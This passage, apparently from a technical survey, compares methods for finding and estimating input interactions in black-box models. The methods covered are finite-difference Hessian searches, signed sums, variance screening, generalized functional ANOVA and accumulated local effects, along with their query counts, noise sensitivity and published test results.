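The product 258 × 63 × 99 is about 1.6 million queries. Finding inputs 1 and 2, which have no interactions, adds only about 1,100.

The obvious alternative is to check each pair directly with four queries. With all other inputs at zero, the combination

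f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

is zero for every pair that does not interact. Checking all 124,750 pairs at nine places (a, b) takes up to 4.5 million queries. But this count repeats many queries. The value f(a, 0) is the same for every pair that contains the first input, and f(0, 0) is the same for all pairs. If the analyst stores these answers, the count falls to about 1.1 million, which is less than Algorithm 3 needs.

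The table extends the comparison to other numbers of inputs, with query counts in millions. It assumes the constants stay the same, although the simulations covered only 100 to 1,000 inputs.

| Inputs | Algorithm 3 | Every pair, four queries per place | Every pair, with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 1,800 | 450 |

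Algorithm 3 uses fewer queries than the stored-answer check once there are a little over 600 inputs. For a model of tabular data with 50 columns, checking every pair is simpler and uses fewer queries. With 10,000 inputs, the random directions save about 99% of the queries.

Algorithm 4 might need far fewer queries. If the constant 5.6 were also enough for it, each Hessian would take 1,137 queries, and 99 base points would take about 113,000. This is only a rough estimate, because Tyagi and colleagues measured the constant only for Algorithm 3.

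### How noise affects the search

Estimating derivatives from differences makes the search sensitive to noise, because it divides small differences between answers by small steps. Suppose that each answer is off by at most ε. The error in a second derivative then has three parts, of order μ_1, μ²/μ_1 and ε/(μμ_1). If the analyst gives both steps the same size μ, the total is of order

μ + ε/μ².

Increasing the step μ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best μ is of order ε^(1/3), which leaves an error of the same order. Detecting a second derivative of size D_2 therefore requires ε to be below a constant times D_2³. Tyagi and colleagues obtain this cubic condition for both algorithms.

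With all constants set to 1 and rounding errors of 10^(-16), the analyst can detect second derivatives above about 0.000005. If the interface rounds its answers to two decimals, ε is 0.005 and the limit rises to about 0.17. The actual limits are higher, since they also increase with k and ρ_m. First derivatives are easier to detect because their error is of order μ² + ε/μ. With the best step, this is of order ε^(2/3), or about 0.03 for ε = 0.005.

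If the noise is Gaussian, the analyst can repeat each query and average the answers until the noise is small enough. The number of repetitions has to be of order ρ_m⁴k log d for Algorithm 3 and ρ_m⁴k⁴ log d for Algorithm 4. Multiplying these by the counts for exact answers gives

| Method | Exact answers | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| At most one partner per input | O(k(log d)²) | O(k²(log d)³) |
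| Algorithm 3 | O(kρ_m(log d)³) | O(ρ_m⁵k²(log d)⁴) |
| Algorithm 4 | O(kρ_m(log d)²) | O(ρ_m⁵k⁵(log d)³) |

Noise reverses the ranking of the two general algorithms, so Algorithm 3 now needs fewer queries than Algorithm 4. Doubling the number of active inputs, k, multiplies the number of noisy queries by 4 for Algorithm 3 and by 32 for Algorithm 4. Algorithm 4 still saves a factor of log d, but that is only about 6 for 500 inputs, while its extra factor of k³ is 125 for five active inputs. Doubling ρ_m multiplies both query counts by 32, so a single input with many partners greatly increases the number of queries a noisy search needs.

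### How large an effect must be

These guarantees apply only to effects that are large enough over a wide enough region. For every interacting pair, Tyagi and colleagues assume that |∂_j∂_k φ_jk| exceeds a known number D_2 on a rectangle with sides of at least a known length λ_2. For every active input without interactions, the first derivative must exceed D_1 on an interval of length at least λ_1. The conference version imposes this first-derivative condition only on inputs without interactions. The longer paper extends it to interacting inputs, because the method for inputs with at most one partner begins by looking for large first derivatives.

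The size D_2 determines how accurate each Hessian must be. The width λ_2 is the maximum grid spacing, so the number of base points grows as 1/λ_2². In the worked count, λ_2 is 1 because the second derivatives of 4x_3x_4 and −5x_4x_5 are constant. Tyagi and colleagues also test functions with sines and exponentials, and for these they set λ_2 to 0.3. The grid then has 81 points for each rule instead of nine, and the same calculation gives about 14.5 million queries.

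The analyst also needs upper bounds on k, ρ_m and the third derivatives. For a trained model, the analyst has to guess these bounds, and a wrong guess can make them miss an interaction. If the interaction is narrower than assumed, it may lie entirely between grid points.

An analyst who is unsure of D_2 should choose a low threshold, since omitting an interacting pair does more harm than including an extra one. A low threshold does not help, however, if the derivative is zero at every base point. This can happen with ReLU networks. The function

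max(0, x1 + x2 + 0.1)

is linear on each side of the line x1 + x2 = −0.1, so its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on that line, where it does not exist. With grid values spaced 0.25 apart, no base point lies on the line. If the steps are small enough, every estimated Hessian is zero and the search misses the interaction completely. Decision trees have the same problem, because they are constant except at their jumps.

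### Signed sums instead of derivatives

Tyagi and Vybiral avoid this problem by comparing query results at points that are far apart. They use the anchored decomposition, so setting an input to zero makes every component that contains it zero.

As before, the analyst splits the inputs into two groups and chooses a base point x. Each input j also gets a random sign β_j. The analyst then makes four queries. Each query keeps the inputs of one sign in group 1 and the inputs of one sign in group 2, and sets all the others to zero. Let Q(s, t) be the answer when the kept inputs have sign s in group 1 and sign t in group 2. The signed sum is

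Q(+,+) − Q(−,+) − Q(+,−) + Q(−,−).

To see what it measures, consider each kind of component:

- The constant appears in all four answers, twice with each sign in the sum, and cancels.
- A one-input component appears in two answers, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels.
- A component for two inputs in the same group cancels in the same way if their signs agree. If their signs differ, no query keeps both inputs, so the component is always zero.
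- A component for two inputs in different groups appears in exactly one answer, with the sign β_jβ_k.

The signed sum therefore equals Σ β_jβ_k φ_jk(x_j, x_k), where the sum runs over the interacting pairs with one input in each group. This equality is exact because it doesn't depend on a step size.

In the running example, put inputs 1 and 3 in group 1 with the value a, and inputs 2 and 4 in group 2 with the value b. Let input 2 have a minus sign and the others a plus sign. The four answers are

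- Q(+,+) = f(a, 0, a, b) = a² + (1 + a)b²
- Q(−,+) = f(0, 0, 0, b) = b²
- Q(+,−) = f(a, b, a, 0) = a² + ab
- Q(−,−) = f(0, b, 0, 0) = 0

and the signed sum is ab² − ab. The first term is the anchored component x3x4², and the second is x2x3 with its sign reversed. Other random signs give other combinations of the same two values, and ℓ1 minimization separates them. If |S_2| is the number of interacting pairs, the number of signed sums needed at each base point is of order |S_2| log(d²/|S_2|).

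For the function max(0, x1 + x2 + 0.1), a signed sum with a = −1 and b = 1 has an absolute value of 0.9, so the interaction that the Hessian missed is easy to see.

**What the method assumes.** Each anchored pair component must exceed a known size D_2 at one point at least. The components need only be Hölder smooth, with known constants L and α. Smoothness ensures that a component that is large at one point is also large at the nearest grid point. If the grid has the values −1, −(m − 1)/m, …, 1, some grid point lies within √2/m of the peak, so the component there is smaller by at most L(√2/m)^α. This loss is at most D_2/3 if

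m ≥ √2(3L/D_2)^(1/α).

If the recovered values are also accurate to within D_2/3, a threshold separates the interacting pairs from the rest. For L = 1 and D_2 = 0.3, each rule needs a grid of 961 points when α = 1 and 81,225 points when α = 1/2, so very rough functions still require large grids.

Decision trees have jumps, so they are not Hölder smooth. The signed sums of four answers are still correct for trees, because the calculation doesn't use smoothness. But without smoothness, the analyst has to assume that each interaction is large on a square of known width to ensure that a grid point falls where the interaction is large.

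**Queries and noise.** With exact answers, finding the pairs and the remaining active inputs takes a number of queries of order

|S_2| log(d²/|S_2|) log d + |S_1| log(d/|S_1|),

where |S_1| is the number of active inputs without interactions. The larger advantage appears with noise, because a signed sum adds four answers and never divides by a small step. The method tolerates errors up to a constant times the size of the effect, instead of its cube. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, repeating each query a number of times of order σ²/D_2² is enough, and this number does not depend on k, ρ_m or d. The total stays proportional to the number of interacting pairs, whereas for Algorithm 3 it grows with the fifth power of ρ_m and the square of k.

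**Higher orders.** The same idea can find interactions of three or more inputs. For order r, the analyst splits the inputs into r groups and combines 2^r answers with alternating signs. Lower-order components cancel, leaving only the r-input components with one input in each group. The analyst starts with the highest order present, finds those interactions, sets their inputs to zero, and continues with the next order down.

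This procedure requires the analyst to know the highest interaction order. If triples are present but the analyst starts with pairs, some of the triples enter the signed sums and look like pairs. The procedure also requires that no input belong to interactions of different orders. For example, if inputs 6, 8 and 9 form a triple and inputs 5 and 6 form a pair, setting input 6 to zero after finding the triple also removes the pair. For orders above two, the proven number of queries grows with the square of the number of interactions instead of in proportion to it. The grid also grows, from 81 points for pairs to 729 for triples when each group has nine values.

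### Screening by the variance of differences

The analyst can also test a single input x_j for interactions with all the others. The analyst sets the other inputs to random values, moves x_j from one fixed value to another, and records the change in f. Components without x_j cancel in this difference. If x_j has no interactions, the change doesn't depend on the other inputs, so its variance over their random values is zero.

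In the running example, moving x1 from 0 to 1 always raises f by 1, so x1 has no interactions. Moving x3 from 0 to 1 changes f by x2 + x4², which has a variance of 19/45. The same move in x2 changes f by x3, and in x4 by 1 + x3, each with a variance of 1/3. This leaves three possible pairs among x2, x3 and x4, and the analyst can check each pair with four queries at each setting of the other inputs. Testing an input at only two values can miss an interaction whose term is equal at both, so trying several pairs of values is safer.

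With 100 random settings, screening 500 inputs takes 100,000 queries, compared with 1.6 million for Algorithm 3. The number of queries grows in proportion to d, but with the constants used above, screening takes fewer queries than Algorithm 3 up to about 50,000 inputs. The saving depends on having few interacting inputs. If all 500 inputs interact with at least one other, screening removes none of them and every pair must still be checked.

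*Meta-ANOVA* (2024) uses the variance of a trained model's finite differences to screen out interactions, then fits a functional ANOVA model to those that remain. A zero variance rules out every larger interaction that contains the inputs that were varied, so the analyst can discard many candidates without testing each one. The paper proves that the screening is consistent, meaning that the probability of a wrong selection tends to zero as the data grows. Tyagi and colleagues instead give a number of queries sufficient for a stated probability of success.

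The two kinds of guarantee also concern different functions. Tyagi and colleagues recover the interactions of the black box itself. If the analyst wants the interactions of the process that generated the training data, the model's errors act like noise that repeated queries cannot remove. A finite difference over r inputs moves each input by a step h, combines the 2^r answers and divides by h^r. If the model is within ε of the true function everywhere, the error in the estimated derivative is of order h + ε/h^r. Choosing h to minimize this gives an error of order ε^(1/(r+1)). For ε = 0.0001 and with constants set to 1, this is 0.01 for one input, 0.05 for a pair and 0.1 for a triple. A model can therefore be accurate enough to identify the inputs that matter but not the interactions among them.

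## When the inputs depend on each other

The estimator queries points throughout the cube, and the averages that define its components weight all parts of the cube equally. But in most data, the inputs depend on each other. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, so a table of heights and weights has almost no rows for some combinations. For these combinations, a trained model's outputs are based on little or no data. Dependence also changes the components, even if the function stays the same.

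### Queries far from the data

Suppose all the training data for a model of two inputs lie in a band along the diagonal of the square, where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.2. The band covers 19% of the square. On a 21 by 21 grid of query points, 342 of the 441 points lie outside the band. On the line where x2 is zero, 16 of the 21 points lie outside it.

A trained model returns a value at these points too, but no training example constrained that value. Compare the two models

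x1x2 and (x1² + x2²)/2.

The two models differ by (x1 − x2)²/2, which is at most 0.02 in the band, so training on slightly noisy data could produce either. At the corner (1, −1), the first model returns −1 and the second returns 1. With uniform averages, the functional ANOVA describes the first as a pure interaction and the second as a sum of two main effects. Both descriptions are correct, but they differ almost entirely because of values outside the band.

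Partial dependence also queries such points. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal. Averaging over x2 at x1 = 0.3 means querying a whole vertical line, but the data cover only a short stretch of it. A simple formula of the correct form might still be reliable on the rest of the line, but a flexible model such as a regression tree can have large errors there.

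### One function, several decompositions

Even if every value of f is trustworthy, the components depend on the distribution used for averaging. Take f = x1x2 and give the inputs the density

p(x1, x2) = (1 + ρx1x2)/4,

where ρ now stands for a number between −1 and 1, not for a degree. Ferrere and colleagues use a three-input version of this density. Each input on its own is still uniform on [-1,1], but the correlation between the two is ρ/3. With ρ = 0.9, the inputs tend to have the same sign, and the density at the corner (1, 1) is 19 times the density at (1, −1).

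For a given x1, the average of x2 is now 0.3x1 instead of zero, so the average of f is 0.3x1². The table shows three answers to whether this curve is a main effect of input 1. Input 2 has the same main effect as input 1, with x2 in place of x1.

| Decomposition | Constant | Main effect of input 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averages | 0 | 0 | x1x2 |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | 0.1 | 0.3(x1² − 1/3) | x1x2 − 0.3(x1² + x2²) + 0.1 |
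| Accumulated local effects | 0.1 | 0.15(x1² − 1/3) | x1x2 − 0.15(x1² + x2²) |

In each row, the constant, the two main effects and the interaction add up to x1x2 at every point of the square.

### The case for treating the inputs as independent

The analyst can keep averaging over a product of one-input distributions, as if the inputs were independent, using either uniform distributions or each input's own distribution in the data. In the example, both choices give the first row of the table for every ρ. If the analyst also keeps the distribution fixed, the components change only when f changes, so the analyst can compare two models trained on different data. The error rates for uniform averages apply unchanged.

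Apley also cites a 1995 thesis by Roosen, which argues that a product distribution avoids mixing an input's direct effect with the effects of inputs correlated with it. For example, if f = x1 and x2 is nearly a copy of x1, the average of f for a given x2 rises with x2, even though f does not depend on x2. A product distribution gives x2 a main effect of zero.

When inputs are highly correlated, importance measures based on separate distributions also tend to disagree drastically with those based on conditional ones, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). Conditional permutation replaces an input's value only with values that fit the other inputs. This avoids unrealistic points but substantially underestimates important inputs that have close correlates. If f = x1 and x2 is nearly a copy of x1, the replacement hardly changes x1, so the only input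 f uses appears unimportant.

Using a product distribution does not prevent queries far from the data. This may not matter for a physics simulator that is valid on the whole square. For a trained model, it depends on whether the analyst wants to know how the model responds to any input or only to inputs like those in the data.

### Generalized functional ANOVA

Replacing each average in the alternating sum with a conditional average, so that only realistic inputs count, can produce an interaction where none exists. For f = x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.9, the average of f for a given x1 is 1.3x1, so the formula would return main effects of 1.3x1 and 1.3x2 and an interaction of −0.3(x1 + x2).

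Hooker's 2007 paper on generalized functional ANOVA instead requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its inputs. For a pair, this means that

E[f_12(x1, x2) g(x1)] = 0 and E[f_12(x1, x2) g(x2)] = 0

for every function g, where E averages over the distribution of the data. Equivalently, f_12 averages to zero given any value of x1 and given any value of x2. We can check this for the interaction in the table. Given x1, the average of x1x2 is 0.3x1² and the average of x2² is 1/3, so the interaction averages to 0.3x1² − 0.3x1² − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0. For f = x1 + x2, the condition gives the main effects x1 and x2 and no interaction.

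The interaction is then only the part of the function that no sum of one-input functions can fit on the data. In the diagonal band, the additive function (x1² + x2²)/2 is within 0.02 of x1x2, so the interaction of x1x2 has a root mean square of at most 0.02. Calling x1x2 nearly additive describes the model's behavior on its data more accurately than calling it a pure interaction.

However, the variances of the components no longer add up to the variance of f. For x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.9, each main effect has a variance of 1/3, but f has a variance of 0.87. The remaining 0.2 comes from the covariance between the main effects and can't be attributed to either one alone. Apley points out that no decomposition with uncorrelated main effects can return x1 and x2 as the main effects of this function. Hooker's condition avoids that problem because it allows the main effects of different inputs to be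 correlated.

Changing the input distribution can move part of a component only into components with fewer inputs. Any function of x1 and x2 splits into a constant, two main effects and one interaction, so a function without interactions among three or more inputs still has none after the change. The estimator's central assumption therefore does not depend on the input distribution.

### Why dividing by the density works

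Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur proved in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) that the decomposition exists and is unique under conditions on the joint density. But computing it meant solving a constrained least-squares problem for all the components together. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) describes this problem as computationally intractable for general dependent inputs and looks for a suitable basis when every input is binary.

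In May 2026, Ferrere and colleagues gave an explicit basis for continuous inputs. It uses the Legendre polynomials x, (3x² − 1)/2, (5x³ − 3x)/2 and so on, each of which averages to zero over [-1,1]. Write L_a for the polynomial of degree a, p_1 for the density of x1 alone and p_12 for the joint density of x1 and x2. Apart from constant factors, the building blocks are

L_a(x1)/p_1(x1) for the main effect of input 1, and

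L_a(x1)L_b(x2)/p_12(x1, x2) for the interaction of inputs 1 and 2.

To see why the division works, multiply a building block for the pair by any function g(x1) and average over the data. This average is an integral weighted by p_12, which cancels the p_12 in the denominator and leaves

∫ L_a(x1)g(x1) dx1 · ∫ L_b(x2) dx2.

The second integral is zero, so the block is uncorrelated with g(x1). By the same argument with the inputs exchanged, it is also uncorrelated with every function of x2. If f has more inputs, integrating over the others first leaves p_12 again.

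The interaction in the table has this form. Multiplying it by 1 + 0.9x1x2 gives

1.09x1x2 − 0.27(x1³x2 + x1x2³) + 0.9(x1² − 1/3)(x2² − 1/3),

and each term has a plain average of zero over either input.

Ferrere and colleagues also prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in these blocks. Dividing a function of x1 and x2 by p_12 gives another function of x1 and x2, so the division can affect components with fewer inputs but not components with more. The analyst can therefore solve for the component with the most inputs first, then for those with fewer. Each step has exactly one solution because the weights 1/p_1, 1/p_12 and so on are positive and bounded.

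The proof requires the joint density to lie between two positive constants everywhere in the cube. This rules out data confined to a band, because the density is then zero on 81% of the square. If a few points lie outside the band, the theorem applies, but the main effects can be very unstable. Adding x1 to one main effect and subtracting x2 from the other changes each by up to 1 but changes their sum by at most 0.2 inside the band.

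**Estimation.** This method queries f only at the data points. Ferrere and colleagues estimate the densities with polynomials, replace very small or negative estimates with a small positive number, typically 0.01, and fit the coefficients by least squares. With polynomials up to degree 10, a model of main effects and pairwise interactions has 2,881 coefficients for 8 inputs and 324,811 for 81.

Ferrere and colleagues leave the convergence rate open. Deriving it would require accounting for the omitted polynomials and for errors in the estimated densities, and the rate may depend on the smoothness of the density as well as that of f. The earlier rates are still useful if the analyst knows the density and can query f anywhere. If f has no higher-order interactions, the estimator from lines and planes gives a surrogate within some error ε of f everywhere, and the analyst can decompose the surrogate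 under the known density without further queries. Since the basis is stable, each component then has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times ε. The exponents in the earlier rates therefore still apply, but the constant can become very large as the minimum density approaches zero.

### Categorical inputs and sparse data

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, March 2026) gives the corresponding construction for categorical inputs. It replaces the Legendre polynomial with a function that is 1 for one category, −1 for the last category and 0 for the rest. Its values sum to zero across the categories, and the analyst again divides by the joint probability of the inputs involved.

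The number of building blocks equals the number of possible combinations of categories. So if every combination has positive probability, the decomposition is unique, and the analyst can find its coefficients by solving one linear system. Ferrere and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 10,000 combinations.

Real tables are usually much sparser. A mushroom dataset with 22 inputs has about 10^14 possible combinations but only 8,124 rows. If r combinations occur, r building blocks are enough to reproduce any function on them, and many different sets of r blocks work.

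In the simplest case, two binary inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A model that returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1) could depend on input 1, on input 2 or on both, and no decomposition can determine which from these two combinations. Ferrere and colleagues go through the blocks from small sets of inputs to large ones and keep each block that adds something new. This favours main effects over interactions, but here it assigns the whole effect to whichever input is listed first.

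Now suppose that (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur but (1, 1) never does. A constant and two main effects can reproduce any three values, so the interaction block is redundant and Ferrere and colleagues leave it out. The logical function OR, for example, equals x1 + x2 on these points. The missing combination also breaks the cancellation behind the division. If q1 and q2 are the probabilities that each input is 1, the interaction block averages to

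(1 − q1 − q2)/(1 − q1 − q2) − q2/q2 − q1/q1 = −1

instead of zero. Keeping the block as an interaction would therefore violate Hooker's condition.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's method, accumulated local effects, averages slopes instead of values. For input 1, the analyst takes the derivative of f with respect to x1, averages it over the data at each value of x1, integrates these averages from the lowest value of x1 upwards, and subtracts the mean of the result. For f = x1x2, the derivative is x2, its average given x1 is 0.3x1, and the integral is 0.15x1² plus a constant.

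This is half the main effect from the generalized functional ANOVA. The average of f given x1 rises both because x1 changes and because the typical x2 changes with it. The accumulated effect leaves out the part due to x2, which here is half of the rise. For standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the same calculation gives an accumulated effect of ρ(x1² − 1)/2, although Apley's paper prints twice this value.

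In practice, the analyst divides the range of x1 into K intervals with about equal numbers of data points. For each point, the analyst queries f twice, with x1 moved to each end of its interval and the other inputs unchanged. The average difference between the two outputs in each interval estimates how much f rises across it. If f = x1 + x2², every difference equals the width of the interval, because x2² cancels. The method therefore returns the correct main effects for any sum of one-input functions, however strongly the inputs depend on each other. It also works for decision trees, since it doesn't require derivatives.

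For a pair of inputs, the intervals form a grid of cells. For each data point, the analyst queries the four corners of its cell and combines the answers with alternating signs, as in the search for interactions. The analyst then averages the results within each cell, adds up the averages across the grid, and subtracts the accumulated main effects to get the interaction.

With n data points and K intervals, a main effect takes 2n queries and a pair takes 4n, regardless of K. Partial dependence takes Kn queries for a main effect and K²n for a pair. For 1,000 points and 50 intervals, that is 2,000 queries instead of 50,000 for a main effect, and 4,000 instead of 2.5 million for a pair.

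In the diagonal band, the method gives x1x2 and (x1² + x2²)/2 nearly the same main effects, about x1²/2 and x2²/2 apart from constants. Models that the data cannot distinguish therefore look alike. Apley argues that a quadratic main effect for x1x2 may be more revealing than a main effect of zero, because with strongly correlated inputs f rises with x1 when x1 is positive and falls when it is negative. But Apley calls the debate largely academic, since nobody should interpret main effects alone when there is a strong interaction.

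Pairwise interactions remain difficult to recover if the data are confined to a band. With 20 intervals per input, 306 of the 400 cells contain no data, and the formula gives no value for an empty cell. The sum from the lowest corner of the square also has to include many of these cells.

### Slopes from the corners of a small cube

*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) treats the choice of query points as a problem in experimental design. Its method, A2D2E, still adds up slopes across intervals but estimates each slope differently. Around every data point, the analyst places a cube with sides of length δ and queries f at all 2^p corners, where p is the number of inputs. To estimate the slope in x1, the analyst takes the average output at the corners where x1 is higher, subtracts the average where it is lower, and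 divides the difference by δ.

This is the slope of the plane fitted to the answers by least squares. If f is linear within the cube and the answers have independent errors of equal variance, the corners form a D-optimal design, meaning that no design of the same size within the cube gives less joint uncertainty about the plane's coefficients.

As the intervals become narrower, the result approaches the accumulated local effect. If h is the width of the widest interval and δ is at most h, Chang and Chang prove that the discretization error is of order

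h + δ².

The δ² arises for the same reason as in the central difference used to search for active inputs. The second-order terms cancel because opposite corners enter the slope with opposite signs. The linear terms of the other inputs also cancel, because each of those inputs takes its higher value at half of the corners on each side. The theorem assumes only two continuous derivatives, but the δ² requires a bound on the third derivatives.

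The h term comes from replacing an integral of slopes with a sum over intervals. Because δ is at most h, this term determines the order of the total error. Much of the h term arises because the estimate stays constant within each interval. If the density and the average slope are smooth enough, joining the values at the interval endpoints with straight lines reduces the order to h².

Chang and Chang also consider an analyst who wants the effects in the process that generated the data. Dividing by a small step magnifies the fitted model's error, as with other finite differences, so the cube has to shrink more slowly than that error.

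The number of queries A2D2E needs grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 1,000 data points and ten inputs, it takes about a million queries for all the main effects together, compared with 20,000 for accumulated local effects. For twenty inputs, A2D2E takes about a billion queries, compared with 40,000 for accumulated local effects.

If f is smooth and its answers are exact, querying all the corners gives the same order of error as the central difference, which takes only two queries per input. The corners are more useful when f is jagged or the answers are noisy, because each slope estimate averages many answers, and the same answers can be reused for every input. The cancellation also works with a subset of the corners, as long as they come in opposite pairs and the signs of different inputs are uncorrelated across them. For ten inputs, 24 well-chosen corners are enough, instead of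 all 1,024.

The corners can also lie further from the data than the points used for accumulated local effects. Each corner is δ√p/2 from its data point, whereas accumulated local effects move a point by at most the width of its interval. If δ equals that width, as it does by default in Chang and Chang's experiments, the distance to the corners exceeds it when there are more than four inputs.

A2D2E estimates only main effects. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) recovers pairwise interactions from local slopes. Within a narrow interval of x1, the slope in x1 varies between data points mainly because of interactions. *SAILS* fits these slopes with a sum of functions, each of one other input, then adds up the fitted functions across the intervals and centres the result. For f = x1x2, the slope in x1 is x2, and adding it up over x1 gives x1x2, up to functions of a single input.

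Heiß and colleagues report that strong correlation limits the method. In the diagonal band, the data near any given x1 cover a range of at most 0.4 in x2. The slopes there show how the two inputs interact within that range, but the analyst can learn the shape of the interaction elsewhere only from queries outside the data.

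## Tests on functions whose components are known

Researchers test their methods on formulas whose components they know in advance, because a proof that the error falls as n^(-3) gives little information about the constant in front and can't reveal a mistake in the code. These tests show whether a method works and how many queries it takes in practice, but not how often trained models meet its assumptions, because the researchers choose the formulas.

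Some tests query the formula itself, so every error comes from the method. Others generate data from the formula, train a model on the data, query the model, and score the result against the formula. These tests also count anything the model failed to learn as an error of the method.

### Finding the active inputs and pairs

Tyagi and colleagues query the formulas directly. They use three functions in which inputs 1 and 2 have no interactions and the interacting pairs are (3,4) and (5,6):

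- quadratic: 2x1 − 3x2² + 4x3x4 − 5x5x6
- sine: 10 sin(πx1) + 5e^(−2x2) + 10 sin(πx3x4) + 5e^(−2x5x6)
- cosine: (10/3)cos(πx1) + 8x1² + 5(x2⁴ − x2² + 0.8x4) + (10/3)cos(πx3x4) + 8(x3x4)² + 5((x5x6)⁴ − (x5x6)² + 0.8x5x6).

A second version of each function has the pair (4,5) in place of (5,6), so input 4 belongs to both pairs. The total number of inputs, d, ranges from 100 to 1,000, and all the others are inactive. A trial succeeds only if the search returns exactly the right inputs and pairs.

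The number of random directions for each gradient is a constant times k log(d/k), where k is the number of active inputs. With exact answers, the success rate jumps to nearly 100% once the constant reaches about 3.8 for pairs without a shared input and about 5.6 for pairs that share one. These thresholds are about the same for every d tested. Tyagi and colleagues recovered the sparse vectors with ALPS, a fast first-order algorithm, and the thresholds may differ for other software.

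The search requires many more queries when the function has a shared input. For the quadratic function with 500 inputs and no shared input, the constant 3.8 gives 101 directions at each of 99 base points, or about 20,000 queries. The version with a shared input requires the 1.6 million queries counted earlier, because the shortcut for inputs with at most one partner no longer applies.

Further tests with 500 inputs vary k and the largest degree ρ_m. The number of queries grows like k log(d/k), so raising k from 5 to 50 multiplies it by about five. It also grows like ρ_m log(d/ρ_m), so raising ρ_m from 2 to 10 multiplies it by about 3.5. These growth rates follow from the design, which used the same formulas to set the number of directions, but the tests provide evidence that this many directions was enough.

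With Gaussian noise, the search takes roughly a hundred times as many queries, because Tyagi and colleagues repeated each query 40 to 100 times in the search for pairs and averaged the answers. The highest noise level they tested had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 4% of the quadratic function's standard deviation, so noisier answers could require far more queries.

The noisy tests also suggest that the proven bounds are pessimistic. By the theorem for Algorithm 3, the number of repetitions should grow in proportion to ρ_m⁴, or by a factor of 625 from degree 2 to degree 10. In the tests, the number was the same for every degree at a given noise level. It also rose much more slowly than the noise. For the quadratic function with a shared input, a hundredfold increase in the noise variance raised the repetitions only from 50 to 90.

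Each setting had only five trials, too few to estimate a success rate. A search that works 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five.

The algorithm also received the bounds that an analyst with a trained model would have to guess. One of these bounds was wrong for the cosine function. Tyagi and colleagues assume that the first derivatives for inputs 1 and 2 exceed 8 on an interval of length 0.3, but the derivatives exceed 8 only within 0.2 of the ends of [-1,1]. The search could still find both inputs because its grid includes the end points.

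These simulations give evidence that the search for inputs and pairs works. None of them measures the error of an estimated component, so only the proofs support the rates n^(-3) and n^(-3/2).

### Finding pairs through a trained network

In *Meta-ANOVA*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) test their screening method on trained neural networks. They take ten formulas, each with ten inputs, from earlier work on detecting interactions. For each formula, they generate 30,000 noise-free examples with independent, uniform inputs and use 10,000 of them to train a network with four hidden layers. The method then ranks the 45 possible pairs of inputs by importance.

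The score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair.

| Method | What it examines | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | tree-based model | 0.764 |
| Additive Groves | tree-based model | 0.870 |
| Meta-ANOVA | outputs of any model | 0.922 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | weights of a neural network | 0.951 |
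| Persistent Interaction Detection | weights of a neural network | 0.957 |

Meta-ANOVA scores nearly as well as the two methods that use the network's weights, although it uses only queries. But Choi and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so the five methods' scores do not all come from the same trained models.

The average hides large differences between formulas. Meta-ANOVA ranks the pairs perfectly for five of them but scores only 0.752 and 0.759 on the two hardest. The formula with the score of 0.759 is

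(arctan x1 + arctan x2)² + max(x3x4 + x6, 0) − 1/(1 + (x4x5x6x7x8)²) + (|x7|/(1 + |x9|))².

Under Choi and colleagues' definition, any two inputs in the five-input term interact, even if their pure interaction is zero. The formula therefore has 14 interacting pairs, nine of which occur only in that term. But the product of five numbers between −1 and 1 is usually close to zero, so the term has a standard deviation below 0.02, compared with about 0.7 for the whole function. A network can predict well without learning the term, so the low score may come more from the network's failure to learn it than from any fault in the screening.

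A separate experiment adds irrelevant inputs to one of the formulas, up to a total of 300, and measures computing time. Going from 50 to 300 inputs multiplies the time for pairs by 21. This is faster than linear growth, which would give a factor of six, although Choi and colleagues call it linear.

### Measuring the error of main effects

Chang and Chang measure how far estimated main effects are from the true ones. Six of their test functions have two to eight inputs and are sums of one-input functions. For such sums, partial dependence, accumulated local effects and their method, A2D2E, estimate the same curves, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

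Each test uses 100 generated examples per input, with added noise whose variance is 30% of the signal's. The black box is a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by averaging the most similar training examples and is therefore unreliable far from the data. Either the inputs are independent, or every input except x1 equals x1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (low dependence) or 0.05 (high dependence). The error is the root mean square over 100 points on each curve, averaged over the inputs and 100 repetitions. The errors for x1 + x2² with a third, irrelevant input are as follows.

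| Dependence | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| Low | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.083 |
| High | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.091 |

With low dependence, partial dependence gives the irrelevant input a clear upward or downward trend, because it queries the model far from the data.

A2D2E has a smaller error than accumulated local effects for all six formulas at all three levels of dependence. It has a smaller error than partial dependence in nine of these 18 cases, all with dependent inputs. Its average reduction in error relative to accumulated local effects is 12% for independent inputs, 17% for low dependence and 14% for high dependence. These results don't clearly support Chang and Chang's claim that the gains over accumulated local effects are largest under high correlation.

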